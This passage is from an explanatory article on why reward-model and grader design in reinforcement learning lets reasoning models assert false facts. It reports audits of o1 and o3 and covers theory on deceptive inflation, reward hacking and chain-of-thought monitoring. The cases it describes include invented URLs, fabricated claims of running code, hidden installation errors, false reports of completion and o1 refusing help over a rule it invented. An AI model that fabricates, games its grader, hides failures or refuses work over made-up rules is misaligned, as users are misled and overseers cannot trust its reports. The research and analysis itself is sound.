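# How reward models let reasoning models assert false facts, and what reduces it

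## How reasoning models are trained and what the grader sees

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it replies to the user. Developers get this behaviour mostly from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but it has also coincided with odd false statements. For example, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, told a user that it had timed a function on its own MacBook, although it had no MacBook and no tool for running code.

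Anyone who reads that reply can tell that part of it is false, but the scoring process in training may be unable to detect this. If the task is to make a function faster, and the score comes from running the function, a sentence about a laptop can't affect the score. Whether training catches such false statements therefore depends largely on what developers score and what they give the grader.

### From predicting text to chasing a score

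Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a text of $T$ tokens as

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

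where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Pretraining pushes this number up for text that people actually wrote. Truth doesn't appear in the formula. People on programming forums say all the time that they timed something on their laptop, so a sentence like o3's is a fairly likely continuation before any reinforcement learning has happened. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, which is still imitation.

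Reinforcement learning changes the target. The model in training is now the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, and anything that scores its outputs is a *grader*, whether a person, a program or another model. In the common setup the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for output $y$ on prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that the penalty is meant to stop the policy from collapsing into gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward function. It does much less to prevent fluent falsehoods, because the reference model assigns them high probability.

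A popular algorithm for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, describe as scoring each attempt relative to a group of attempts at the same prompt. In its usual form the update for attempt $i$ scales with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gets it right three times, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each right attempt gets $A \approx 1.29$ and each wrong one $A \approx -0.77$. The algorithm then applies that value to every token of the attempt. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a structural weakness of current methods that score whole responses, because correct and incorrect steps in the same response receive the same signal. A false remark in a right attempt gets the same positive signal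 as the correct derivation next to it, while a false remark in a wrong attempt gets the same negative signal as everything else there.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how closely o3's training matches any of this. It has said that it trains its o-series models, which include o3, by reinforcement learning to think before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a much newer model, has almost the same passage and leaves out which graders scored the attempts. Any link between the MacBook sentence and a particular reward is therefore an inference.

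### Where the score comes from

The simplest score is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result. A program compares the model's answer with a known one, or runs its code against tests. Researchers call training with this kind of rule-based checker reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker takes few resources to run and is hard to sway with persuasive wording, but it covers only part of what people want from a model. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that rule-based rewards work only in domains with checkable answers, and that even there they can mark a right answer wrong. Sang and colleagues describe open-ended research reports as a hard case because readers judge them on qualities such as insight. They also warn that outcome-driven training on the open web may amplify hallucinations by rewarding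 spurious correlations, though they present this as a challenge for the field and don't report a measurement of it.

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers can train a *reward model*. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict which one they preferred. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right),$$

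with $\sigma$ the logistic function, so a response that scores two points higher should win about 88% of the time. The network learns what the raters liked. That tracks truth where the raters could check, and elsewhere it tracks whatever made a response look right to them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as examples of features that consistently won approval and that a policy can then exploit.

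The other option is to have a language model score the response directly. This costs far less than human raters, but Wang and colleagues note that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots. In recent work the judge often gets a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the task. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) is a typical example. The policy produces eight responses per prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini checks each one against each criterion, and the reward is a weighted fraction of the criteria met, with weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity. Other criteria count only as penalties, and the total can't fall below zero. With three ordinary criteria, one at each weight, a response that meets the heaviest and the lightest gets 1.3 out of 1.9, or about 0.68. Adding an invented detail that no criterion mentions doesn't change that score.

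The test at the end of training may not expose such a detail either. *Rubricon* (2026) compares automatically generated rubrics as training rewards, and it uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to judge responses both during training and in the held-out evaluation. Experts wrote the evaluation rubrics, which helps, but if the judge tends to miss a certain kind of falsehood, it could do so in both stages.

"Critic" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, it is a component that estimates how much reward the policy can expect from a given point, and training uses the estimate to make its updates less noisy. GRPO is partly an attempt to do without this component. Elsewhere, a critic is a model that examines an output and reports its faults, as in Constitutional AI, where a model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles. Below, "critic"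 always has the second meaning.

### What a grader may be given

The same grader can catch or miss the same false sentence depending on its inputs. The list below orders these inputs roughly by how much they let the grader check.

- The final answer alone. The grader can check whether it matches the reference, or whether the code passes. Every other sentence in the reply is out of reach.
- The whole reply. Now the grader can check the argument for consistency, spot a claim that is absurd on its face, and compare the text with the rubric. It can't see what the model did, so it has to take "I re-ran the calculation" on trust. Such sentences may even help. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* lists among the faults of rubric scores that they reward visible effort such as self-correction and re-verification, so a policy can inflate them without improving its answer.
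- The chain of thought. This can show that the model worked something out and then told the user something else.
- The trajectory log, the record of which tools the model called and what they returned. The log settles whether code ran, whether a page opened and what the tests printed.
- Web access or reference documents. With these a grader can check statements about the world. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge scores responses with grounding material that the policy never sees, and the rubrics come from a corpus of roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents.

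A claim is *unverified* when the grader cannot check it or does not try to. Whether a claim is unverified therefore depends on both the claim and the grader. For example, a claim can stop being unverified when someone adds a log file to the grader's prompt and the grader uses it to check the claim.

Web access requires the most computation of these inputs, as a procedure in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows. o3 first lists every factual claim in a response that is relevant to the prompt. OpenAI then groups the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to a copy of o3 with a browser, which marks each claim true, false or unsure. For a related grader with web access, run on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI had people assess the same claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch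 real errors that the people had missed. This is encouraging, but it is OpenAI's assessment of its own grader. The card presents both graders as ways to measure a finished model, and running an agentic search for every ten claims would take a lot of computation if repeated for every attempt in a training run.

Developers often withhold the chain of thought from the grader on purpose. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a chain of thought is worth reading because it may contain information that the rewards discourage in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. If a grader penalises that information in the chain of thought, the policy may learn to stop writing it down. Developers who worry about this instead let a *monitor* read the chain of thought, meaning a model that flags suspicious behaviour without affecting the reward. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior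 and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read the chain of thought of another, o3-mini, during coding tasks. They found that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5's reasoning model also support this finding.

The separation doesn't always hold in practice, and even a developer can be wrong about what its grader sees. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, admitted that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

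### Four kinds of false claim

It helps to sort false claims by what they are about, since that decides which input would expose them.

| The claim is about | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world | A citation to a journal article that doesn't exist | Web access or a reference document |
| The model's actions | "I ran this code", when no code ran | The trajectory log |
| Possessions or experiences | Owning a laptop, or having overheard a conversation at a conference | The reply itself, for a grader that knows a language model wrote it |
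| Completion | "All tests pass", when two of them failed | The log, or running the tests again |

Models made false claims about the outside world long before anyone trained them to reason, and users of o3 complained about these too. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi quotes an early user, Peter Wildeford, who found the model trying to sneak fabricated information into his email drafts. The other three kinds of false claim are about the model itself. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had finished tasks that it hadn't, and fabricated prior experiences.

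False claims about actions are easy to confuse with false claims of completion. In a false claim about an action, or *fabricated action*, the model reports an action that didn't happen. A false claim of completion can follow a real action, as when a model runs the tests, gets two failures and reports success. A grader that checks only whether the log contains a test run would pass that report.

Claims about possessions seem the easiest to catch, since a grader needs no outside evidence to know that a language model owns no laptop. But the grader also needs a reason to penalize the claim, and someone writing a rubric for a coding task lists what good code should do and is unlikely to add a line about imaginary hardware. The MacBook sentence contains two claims, one about a possession and one about an action, and an outcome reward would have missed both.

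### Error, bluff and lie

Sorting by subject does not show what was going on in the model. Suppose it reports that a function takes 4.2 milliseconds when the true figure is 42. If the model ran the code and misread the output, that is an *error*, because it had grounds for the claim but they were bad or it misread them. If it had no measurement and produced a plausible number as if it had measured it, that is a *bluff*, and it may have had no view on whether 4.2 was right. The 4.2 figure is a *lie* only if the model represents it as false and asserts it anyway.

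*Hallucination* can refer to any of these. Srivastava and Aggarwal use it for plausible but factually incorrect output, so the word doesn't indicate what the model represented as true. An evaluator could label all three versions of the 4.2 as hallucinations.

Researchers at Anthropic similarly treat lying as generating statements that the model believes to be false. Showing that a model lied therefore requires evidence of what it believed, and the falsehood of the statement isn't enough. An empty trajectory log proves that no code ran, and perhaps that the information was available to the model, but it doesn't establish belief, because a model can fail to use information it has. Better evidence would be a chain of thought that contradicts the reply, or reliably correct answers to the same question in settings where nothing rewards the false answer. In principle, measurements of the model's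 internal activations could also help.

In practice, judging whether a model's false claim is deliberate depends mostly on its chain of thought. Halstead and Westover, writing about o3-mini, observe that when a model without one claims to have done something beyond its abilities, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deliberate deception. They gave o3-mini requests such as executing a piece of code by hand exactly as written, and they say that difficult requests of this sort frequently bring out intentional deception in the chain of thought. If a model writes "I can't run this, I'll make up a result", its false claim is almost certainly deliberate. The absence of such a line is only weak evidence of honesty, because the chain of thought is an incomplete record of how the model reached its reply. It is weaker evidence now than it was in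 2025, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there.

OpenAI's definition of *deception* avoids some of this difficulty because it includes no condition about belief. In the GPT-5 card, a model deceives when its reply to the user "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". A mismatch between the reply and the chain of thought or the log is enough, so o3's claim to have timed the function counts whether o3 was lying or bluffing. An invented journal article doesn't count unless the chain of thought shows the model doubting it or making it up. Read strictly, the definition also excludes o3's claim to own a laptop, since owning one is neither reasoning nor an action. But the same section of the card gives fabricated experiences as an example of o3's deception,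 so OpenAI evidently means the term a bit more broadly than its written definition.

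## Theory: why an unchecked claim can earn reward

Suppose a policy attempts the same coding task twice. Both attempts end in identical code and the sentence "I ran the tests and they pass", but the policy ran the tests only in the first attempt. A grader that sees only the replies, and not the trajectory logs, has no basis for scoring them differently.

### Same view, same score

Write $y$ for everything the policy did in an attempt, including its tool calls, and $o(y)$ for the part that the score depends on. The score is then $g(o(y))$ for some function $g$, and

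$$o(y_{\text{true}}) = o(y_{\text{false}}) \;\Rightarrow\; r(y_{\text{true}}) = r(y_{\text{false}}).$$

If the grader only runs the code, falsely claiming "I ran the tests" earns the same reward as admitting "I didn't run the tests." A judge that reads the reply can be worse, because it may score the false claim higher.

When two outputs earn the same score, the penalty for drifting from the reference model settles how often the policy produces each. The objective given earlier, expected score minus $\beta$ times the drift, has a standard solution in which the odds between two outputs are

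$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{false}} \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{true}} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{false}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{true}} \mid x)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{false}} - r_{\text{true}}}{\beta}\right).$$

When both versions get equal scores, the last factor is 1, so if the reference model wrote the false version twice as often as the true one, the ideal trained policy does too. But small differences in score have large effects. With $\beta = 0.05$, scoring the false version just 0.1 higher multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Real training only approaches this solution. It may also make the policy more honest indirectly, if honesty learned on tasks with a better-informed grader carries over to this one.

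So the reference model's own falsehoods matter, and theory gives a reason to expect some. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed pretraining on error-free text. They proved that for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text will have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear in the text exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound concerns facts about the world, so it doesn't cover claims such as "I timed this on my laptop".

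Wang and colleagues build a broader account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, on the same kind of tie. They propose that graders reduce many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, and that optimisation then favours whichever takes less effort to produce. But a tie in scores doesn't by itself favour the easier output, so the explanation also needs something that puts length or effort at a disadvantage, such as a cap on tokens.

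### When a false claim pays

Most graders catch some falsehoods. Suppose the policy hasn't done the work and can either claim that it has or admit that it hasn't. Let the false claim earn $b$ if the grader misses it and $-\lambda$ if the grader catches it, which happens with probability $q$. Let the admission earn $h$. The false claim has the higher expected score when

$$(1-q)\,b - q\lambda > h, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{b-h}{b+\lambda}.$$

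With $b = 1$ and $h = 0.2$, the thresholds are as follows.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | False claim pays if detection is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty, the grader has to catch more than four in five false claims before honesty earns more reward than making them. This applies to any scheme whose scores can't go below zero, like the long-document reward described earlier, because catching a false claim can at most reduce the score to zero.

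A heavy penalty can make up for rare checks. Suppose a developer runs a web search on only one attempt in five, and the search exposes 80% of the false claims it covers. Then $q = 0.16$, and honesty earns more reward on average once the penalty $\lambda$ exceeds 4. But at $q = 0$ the grader never applies the penalty, so increasing it doesn't help. The developer then has to give the grader better evidence or raise $h$.

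Raising $h$ works well when combined with some detection. At $\lambda = 1$, moving $h$ from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the threshold, from 0.4 to 0.2. Without detection ($q = 0$), raising $h$ works only if the admission earns at least as much as the claim, and then a policy gains nothing by doing the work. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a related problem with rewards that score a model's stated confidence along with its answer. Under some of these rewards, a model could earn more by being wrong on purpose, and the trained models mostly did so by abstaining.

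Penalties also do damage when the grader makes the opposite mistake. Let $f$ be the probability that it flags a true claim as false. By the same algebra, a policy that did the work scores better by saying so than by denying it only when $f < (b-h)/(b+\lambda)$. For both kinds of policy to gain from honesty, the threshold has to lie between the two rates:

$$f < \frac{b-h}{b+\lambda} < q.$$

With $q = 0.5$, $f = 0.1$ and the values of $b$ and $h$ above, any penalty between 0.6 and 7 works. If the false-alarm rate is 0.45, the upper limit falls to about 0.78. If the grader flags true claims as often as false ones, no choice of $\lambda$ and $h$ works. Success depends on how well the grader separates true claims from false ones, and a larger penalty doesn't improve that.

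The analysis so far compares payoffs, but training can only act on outputs that the policy produces. If a policy admits failure in 1% of its attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain an admission, and $h$ will have no effect in the other 92%.

### How training reinforces a habit that nobody rewarded

In the cases so far, a false claim earned reward because a grader accepted it. False claims can also spread under a grader that never reads them. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, with an outcome reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. In four attempts, it reports early in its working the output of a Python tool it doesn't have, then continues from that invented output. Three of these four attempts reach the right answer, compared with one of the four that involve no invented tool.

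Half the attempts are right, so the mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO therefore gives each right attempt an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$.

| Attempts | Right | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with an imagined tool | 3 | 1 | $+2$ |
| Four without | 1 | 3 | $-2$ |

The tokens where the model announces the tool also receive these advantages, so on balance the update makes the model more likely to imagine a tool, even though the designers chose to reward only the final answer.

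It is possible to say how strong this push is. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy imagines a tool, and suppose that a single adjustable number $z$ controls it through $p = \sigma(z)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. For large groups, the average push on $z$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where the two $\mu$'s are the success rates with and without the imagined tool. In the example this is $0.25 \times 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.25$. Only the difference in success rates sets the direction, and it makes no difference whether the tool exists. As $p$ nears 1 the push fades, but the habit stays, because the groups then contain hardly any attempts without the tool to compare it with.

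With only eight attempts, the split could be luck. If the imagined tool made no difference, at least three of the four right answers would still fall in the imagined-tool half about 24% of the time (17 of the 70 ways to distribute four right answers over eight attempts). But chance produces the opposite split equally often, so its effect tends to cancel over many prompts, while the effect of a real difference in success rates accumulates. A real difference is plausible, because pretending to run a program may lead a policy to write out intermediate values that it would otherwise skip, and those could help it reach the answer.

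An outcome reward can select for a false premise early in the working, but it leaves a false closing remark to random drift. Suppose the policy has already settled on its answer and then adds "I checked this in Python" with probability 0.3. The added line can't change the score. In right attempts, the line appears 30% of the time, and each appearance pushes $z$ up by 0.7. It is absent the other 70% of the time, and each absence pushes $z$ down by 0.3. On average, these effects cancel exactly, and the same holds with the signs reversed for wrong attempts. A false remark in a right attempt does get a positive signal, but so do the honest endings of other right attempts. The two kinds of false claim aren't fully separate, since the same weights produce both, and a policy that has learned to imagine tools in its chain of thought might well mention them in its reply.

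Some developers replace the group average with the learned value estimator used in actor-critic methods, which assigns credit more precisely. In the example, a good estimator would predict an average reward of 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after the policy imagines a tool, and 0.25 after it proceeds without one. It would credit the token that introduced the imagined tool with a gain of 0.25.

The estimator can't correct the grader, though, because it learns by fitting the grader's scores. Where a true and a false claim lead to the same expected score, the best prediction is the same for both, and the difference between them is zero:

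$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{true claim}] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{false claim}] \;\Rightarrow\; V(\text{true claim}) = V(\text{false claim}).$$

Giving the estimator the trajectory log doesn't change this. It could then detect that no code ran, but its training target would still be the score from a grader that lacked that information.

### When the reward leaves something out

People want more from a reply than truth, and a reward usually covers only a few of the things they want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the general effects of an objective that is incomplete in this way. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only $J < L$ of these attributes and increases with each one it includes. A resource constraint forces trade-offs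 between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one and get a higher proxy score, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility is guaranteed to fall below any given level, rather than stopping at a tolerable one. An attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough, and for every utility level, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a site that ranks posts by advertising income and the quality of interactions, but not by variety or community health.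 Total utility rises at first and later falls below where it began, whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

How far this applies to false claims depends on whether the work needed to make a claim true uses resources that could otherwise raise the score. For example, reading twelve sources uses tokens that the policy could use for its answer, while falsely stating that it read them takes one sentence. But leaving out an imaginary laptop takes no more resources than mentioning one, so the theorems give no reason to expect that falsehood. The theorems also assume that the robot optimises the proxy completely, whereas developers stop training at some point and penalise drift from the reference model.

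Cost also explains why rewards leave out some attributes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts between people, in which the parties leave out terms that would be too expensive to enforce. Similarly, a developer who can't afford an agentic search for every ten claims will probably leave factual accuracy out of the reward, however much they care about it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can partly remedy the problem by continuing to revise the proxy as the robot works.

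### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Another kind of gap arises when the evaluator cares about the right things but has to infer them from incomplete evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who compares pairs of attempts without seeing everything that happened in them. The person forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief, with choice probabilities given by the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model is fitted to these preferences as though the person had seen everything, training on its rewards maximises how good attempts look to that person.

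Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. The evaluator's *overestimation error* is how much an attempt's apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, when it increases the average overestimation error and also looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* when it reduces the evaluator's underestimation but achieves a lower true return, for instance by spending effort on proving that it did something.

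Their central theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation, and that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons. If training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one.

Their main example concerns hidden errors. A policy has installed graphics drivers and can go on to install CUDA, a software package for Nvidia graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. Stopping after the drivers has a true return of 1, and a failed installation with a visible error has a return of $-4$. The policy can also switch off error messages before it tries. A failure then has a return of $-4-r$, where $r$ is how much the evaluator minds the concealment, but it leaves the same log as stopping early. Let $p_H$ be the evaluator's suspicion, on seeing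 that log, that it conceals a failure. The log then looks worth

$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H\,(-4-r) = 1 - p_H\,(5+r).$$

Hiding an error beats showing it when this exceeds $-4$, or equivalently when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

This is the detection threshold from above, with $b = 1$, $h = -4$, $\lambda = 4 + r$ and suspicion in place of detection. For $r = 5$, the policy hides errors unless the evaluator is at least 50% suspicious. At 30% suspicion, the evaluator estimates the return of a hidden failure as $-2$ when it is really $-9$, an overestimate of 7. When Lang and colleagues trained policies in small simulations, the behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

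More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the installation is likely to fail, it is best to stop after the drivers. But at $r = 5$ and a suspicion of 60%, stopping honestly looks like $-5$, which is worse than a visible failure. The policy then attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to have something to show in the log. A grader that flags true claims causes similar harm.

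A reward model that accounted for the evaluator's limited view would help. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases where ordinary training had gone wrong. Assuming they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly, they got the optimal policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't contain enough information to determine the right reward. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the policy had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons between logs can reveal how much the evaluator values each outcome.

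The analysis doesn't cover the case in which the policy tells the evaluator what happened. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the policy's actions, and they mention an AI that falsely reports growing investments as a problem outside their model. A model's false claim that it ran the tests is the same kind of problem. Free-form claims seem likely to make matters worse, because a policy can write them whether or not they are true, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

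### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Even a grader with perfect information about the answer can reward a bluff if it gives no credit for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues define a binary grader as one that scores every response as 0 or 1 and gives all abstentions 0. They observe that abstaining is never a test-taker's best response under such a grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above 0. The proof, which they call trivial, assumes that the test-taker knows how the grading works, but assumes nothing about how the model works inside. The result applies equally to a model that can search the web and finds nothing.

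Their argument is mainly about benchmarks. They examined ten popular ones and found that nine used binary grading, and developers pick models partly by such scores. The argument also applies to training when the reward is binary, as with the outcome reward in the GRPO example. When a language model does the grading, it may accept some wrong answers, which makes a guess more likely to earn reward. If a policy has a 20% chance of being right and the judge passes a tenth of wrong answers, the policy has a 28% chance of being rewarded.

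The proposed correction is to charge for errors and to announce the charge. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - (1-p)L$ from answering. This is positive when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty has to be

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$ this gives $0.75/0.25 = 3$. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for this case, which doesn't match its formula.) At 80% confidence, the expected value of answering is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, so the model should answer. At 70% it is $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain. The detection threshold gives the same result with $b = 1$, $h = 0$, $\lambda = 3$ and $q = 1 - p$.

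In the later, peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can create the same incentive by scoring an abstention $t$ and an error zero. Subtracting $t$ from the scores $1, t, 0$ for a correct answer, an abstention and an error, then dividing by $1-t$, gives $1, 0, -L$, where $L = t/(1-t)$. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the two schemes produce identical advantages. Choosing between "punishing errors" and "rewarding honesty" can therefore make no difference to the training signal.

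Stating the penalty in the prompt matters because the right confidence threshold depends on the use. A fixed penalty that the prompt doesn't mention trains one level of caution into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a fixed penalty gives a single balance between accuracy and how many questions the model answers.

Telling a model the penalty for errors doesn't guarantee that it will abstain when it should. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, 4,326 factual questions and told them how answers would be scored. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher. But at a penalty of 3, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Years of binary grading could have trained them to guess,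 but a model that overestimates its own knowledge would also produce this result.

OpenAI, where three of the original paper's four authors worked, says in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

### From incentive to cause

These results describe which outputs a reward favours, but they don't show why a model made a particular false claim. For example, o3 claimed to have timed a function on its MacBook. That claim could be left over from pretraining because no grader ever discouraged it. Training could also have made such claims more common, either because imagining a computer helped o3 reach right answers or because some judge scored replies higher when they mentioned a measurement. The theory allows all three explanations, and the claim's wording doesn't show which is right. Telling them apart requires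 training the same model under different rewards and counting its false claims before and after, as several experiments discussed below do.

The theory also doesn't establish whether a model knows that its claim is false. The threshold doesn't depend on belief, because an error, a bluff and a lie all earn $b$ if the grader misses the falsehood. Kalai and colleagues consider what a test-taker believes only to work out its best response. A policy can reach that response through many small training updates without estimating the odds.

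What a policy can learn about its grader may affect its honesty more than what it knows about the claim. Suppose the grader catches every false claim on 90% of prompts and none on the rest, with no penalty and with $b$ and $h$ as before. A policy that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt faces an average detection rate of 0.9, above the threshold of 0.8, so it earns the most reward by being honest on every prompt. A policy that can distinguish them earns the most by being honest on the 90% and making false claims on the other 10%. The same reward can therefore favour honesty in a weaker model and selective dishonesty in a more capable one.

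## Audits that caught models inventing sources, tools and experiences

Much of the early evidence that reasoning models make false claims about themselves comes from audits, in which testers give a finished model many prompts and look for false statements in its replies. The audits below cover OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 that are no longer current, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 makes fewer such claims than o3 did. The audits are still useful because they show in detail what the false claims look like, and debate about them led to several competing explanations that researchers can test.

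### Twelve brownie links

The first *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, September 2024) covers o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. OpenAI gave the model about 100,000 synthetic prompts that imitated ChatGPT conversations. As a monitor, it used GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't write a chain of thought. GPT-4o read each chain of thought and reply, and looked for cases where o1-preview knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something crucial.

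The monitor flagged 0.8% of the responses. OpenAI classed nearly half of these (0.38% of all responses) as intentional hallucinations, meaning the chain of thought contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was incorrect. These hallucinations occurred mainly when a user asked for articles, websites or books, which the model couldn't look up without web access.

In OpenAI's example, a user who has been discussing brownie recipes asks for more references. The model's chain of thought says that it can't retrieve actual URLs, "so should format plausible ones". Its reply lists twelve references that, according to OpenAI, don't exist. One is a supposed recipe on the baking site Sally's Baking Addiction, with a link and a summary of its advice.

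A few other responses (0.02%) were overconfident. One user asked which word appeared in six gaming texts. In its chain of thought, the model chose "Magic", noted that it couldn't be sure, and also considered "Battle" and "Hope". It then answered "Magic" without mentioning the doubt and said that the term often came up in one of the sources. This looks like a bluff rather than a lie, since the model seems to have had no settled view on whether the answer was right.

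OpenAI (2024) repeated the exercise in December for the full o1 model, and the counts fell sharply.

| Category | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 | 180 |
| Intentional hallucination | 389 | 43 |
| Unintentional hallucination | 183 | not listed |
| Overconfident answer | 18 | not listed |
| Invented policy | not listed | 91 |
| Other | 221 | 46 |

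In the "invented policy" cases, o1 imagined a rule and withheld help because of it. For example, it refused to write a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be cheating. (The December card's description of the method still mentions o1-preview's responses, probably a leftover from September, but it presents the results as o1's.)

The evidence of intent is stronger in some cases than in others. OpenAI's example of intentional hallucination by o1 comes from a request for papers about detectors. OpenAI says the chain of thought suggests the model knew it couldn't find references. But the printed excerpt, which omits parts of the chain of thought, doesn't show the model acknowledging this. It lists a paper on X-ray optics that OpenAI couldn't find in a quick search.

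The monitor was right only 92% of the time on a small test set. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses in the main run, it would have produced about 8,000 false alarms, ten times the total number of flags. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower on ordinary responses. The run gives no similar limit on how many deceptive responses the monitor missed.

An average over all prompts is also a poor measure of the risk for a user who wants sources. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts included a request for references. If 1% did, and all 389 of o1-preview's intentional hallucinations occurred in response to them, the rate for those prompts would be about 38%.

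### Whether the model knew the links were false

OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor caught no case of o1-preview deceiving users for any reason other than satisfying their request. But invented links don't satisfy a request for references, because users want real ones. When a critic of the system card asked o1-preview about this, it responded that users generally expect links to real, accessible resources. A grader that can't open links might still reward invented ones.

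OpenAI itself raises the possibility that deception could emerge from reward hacking, for instance if optimising for user satisfaction led to overly agreeable or inaccurate replies. Readers of the card proposed a more specific mechanism. It requires four things to be true of o1-preview's training:

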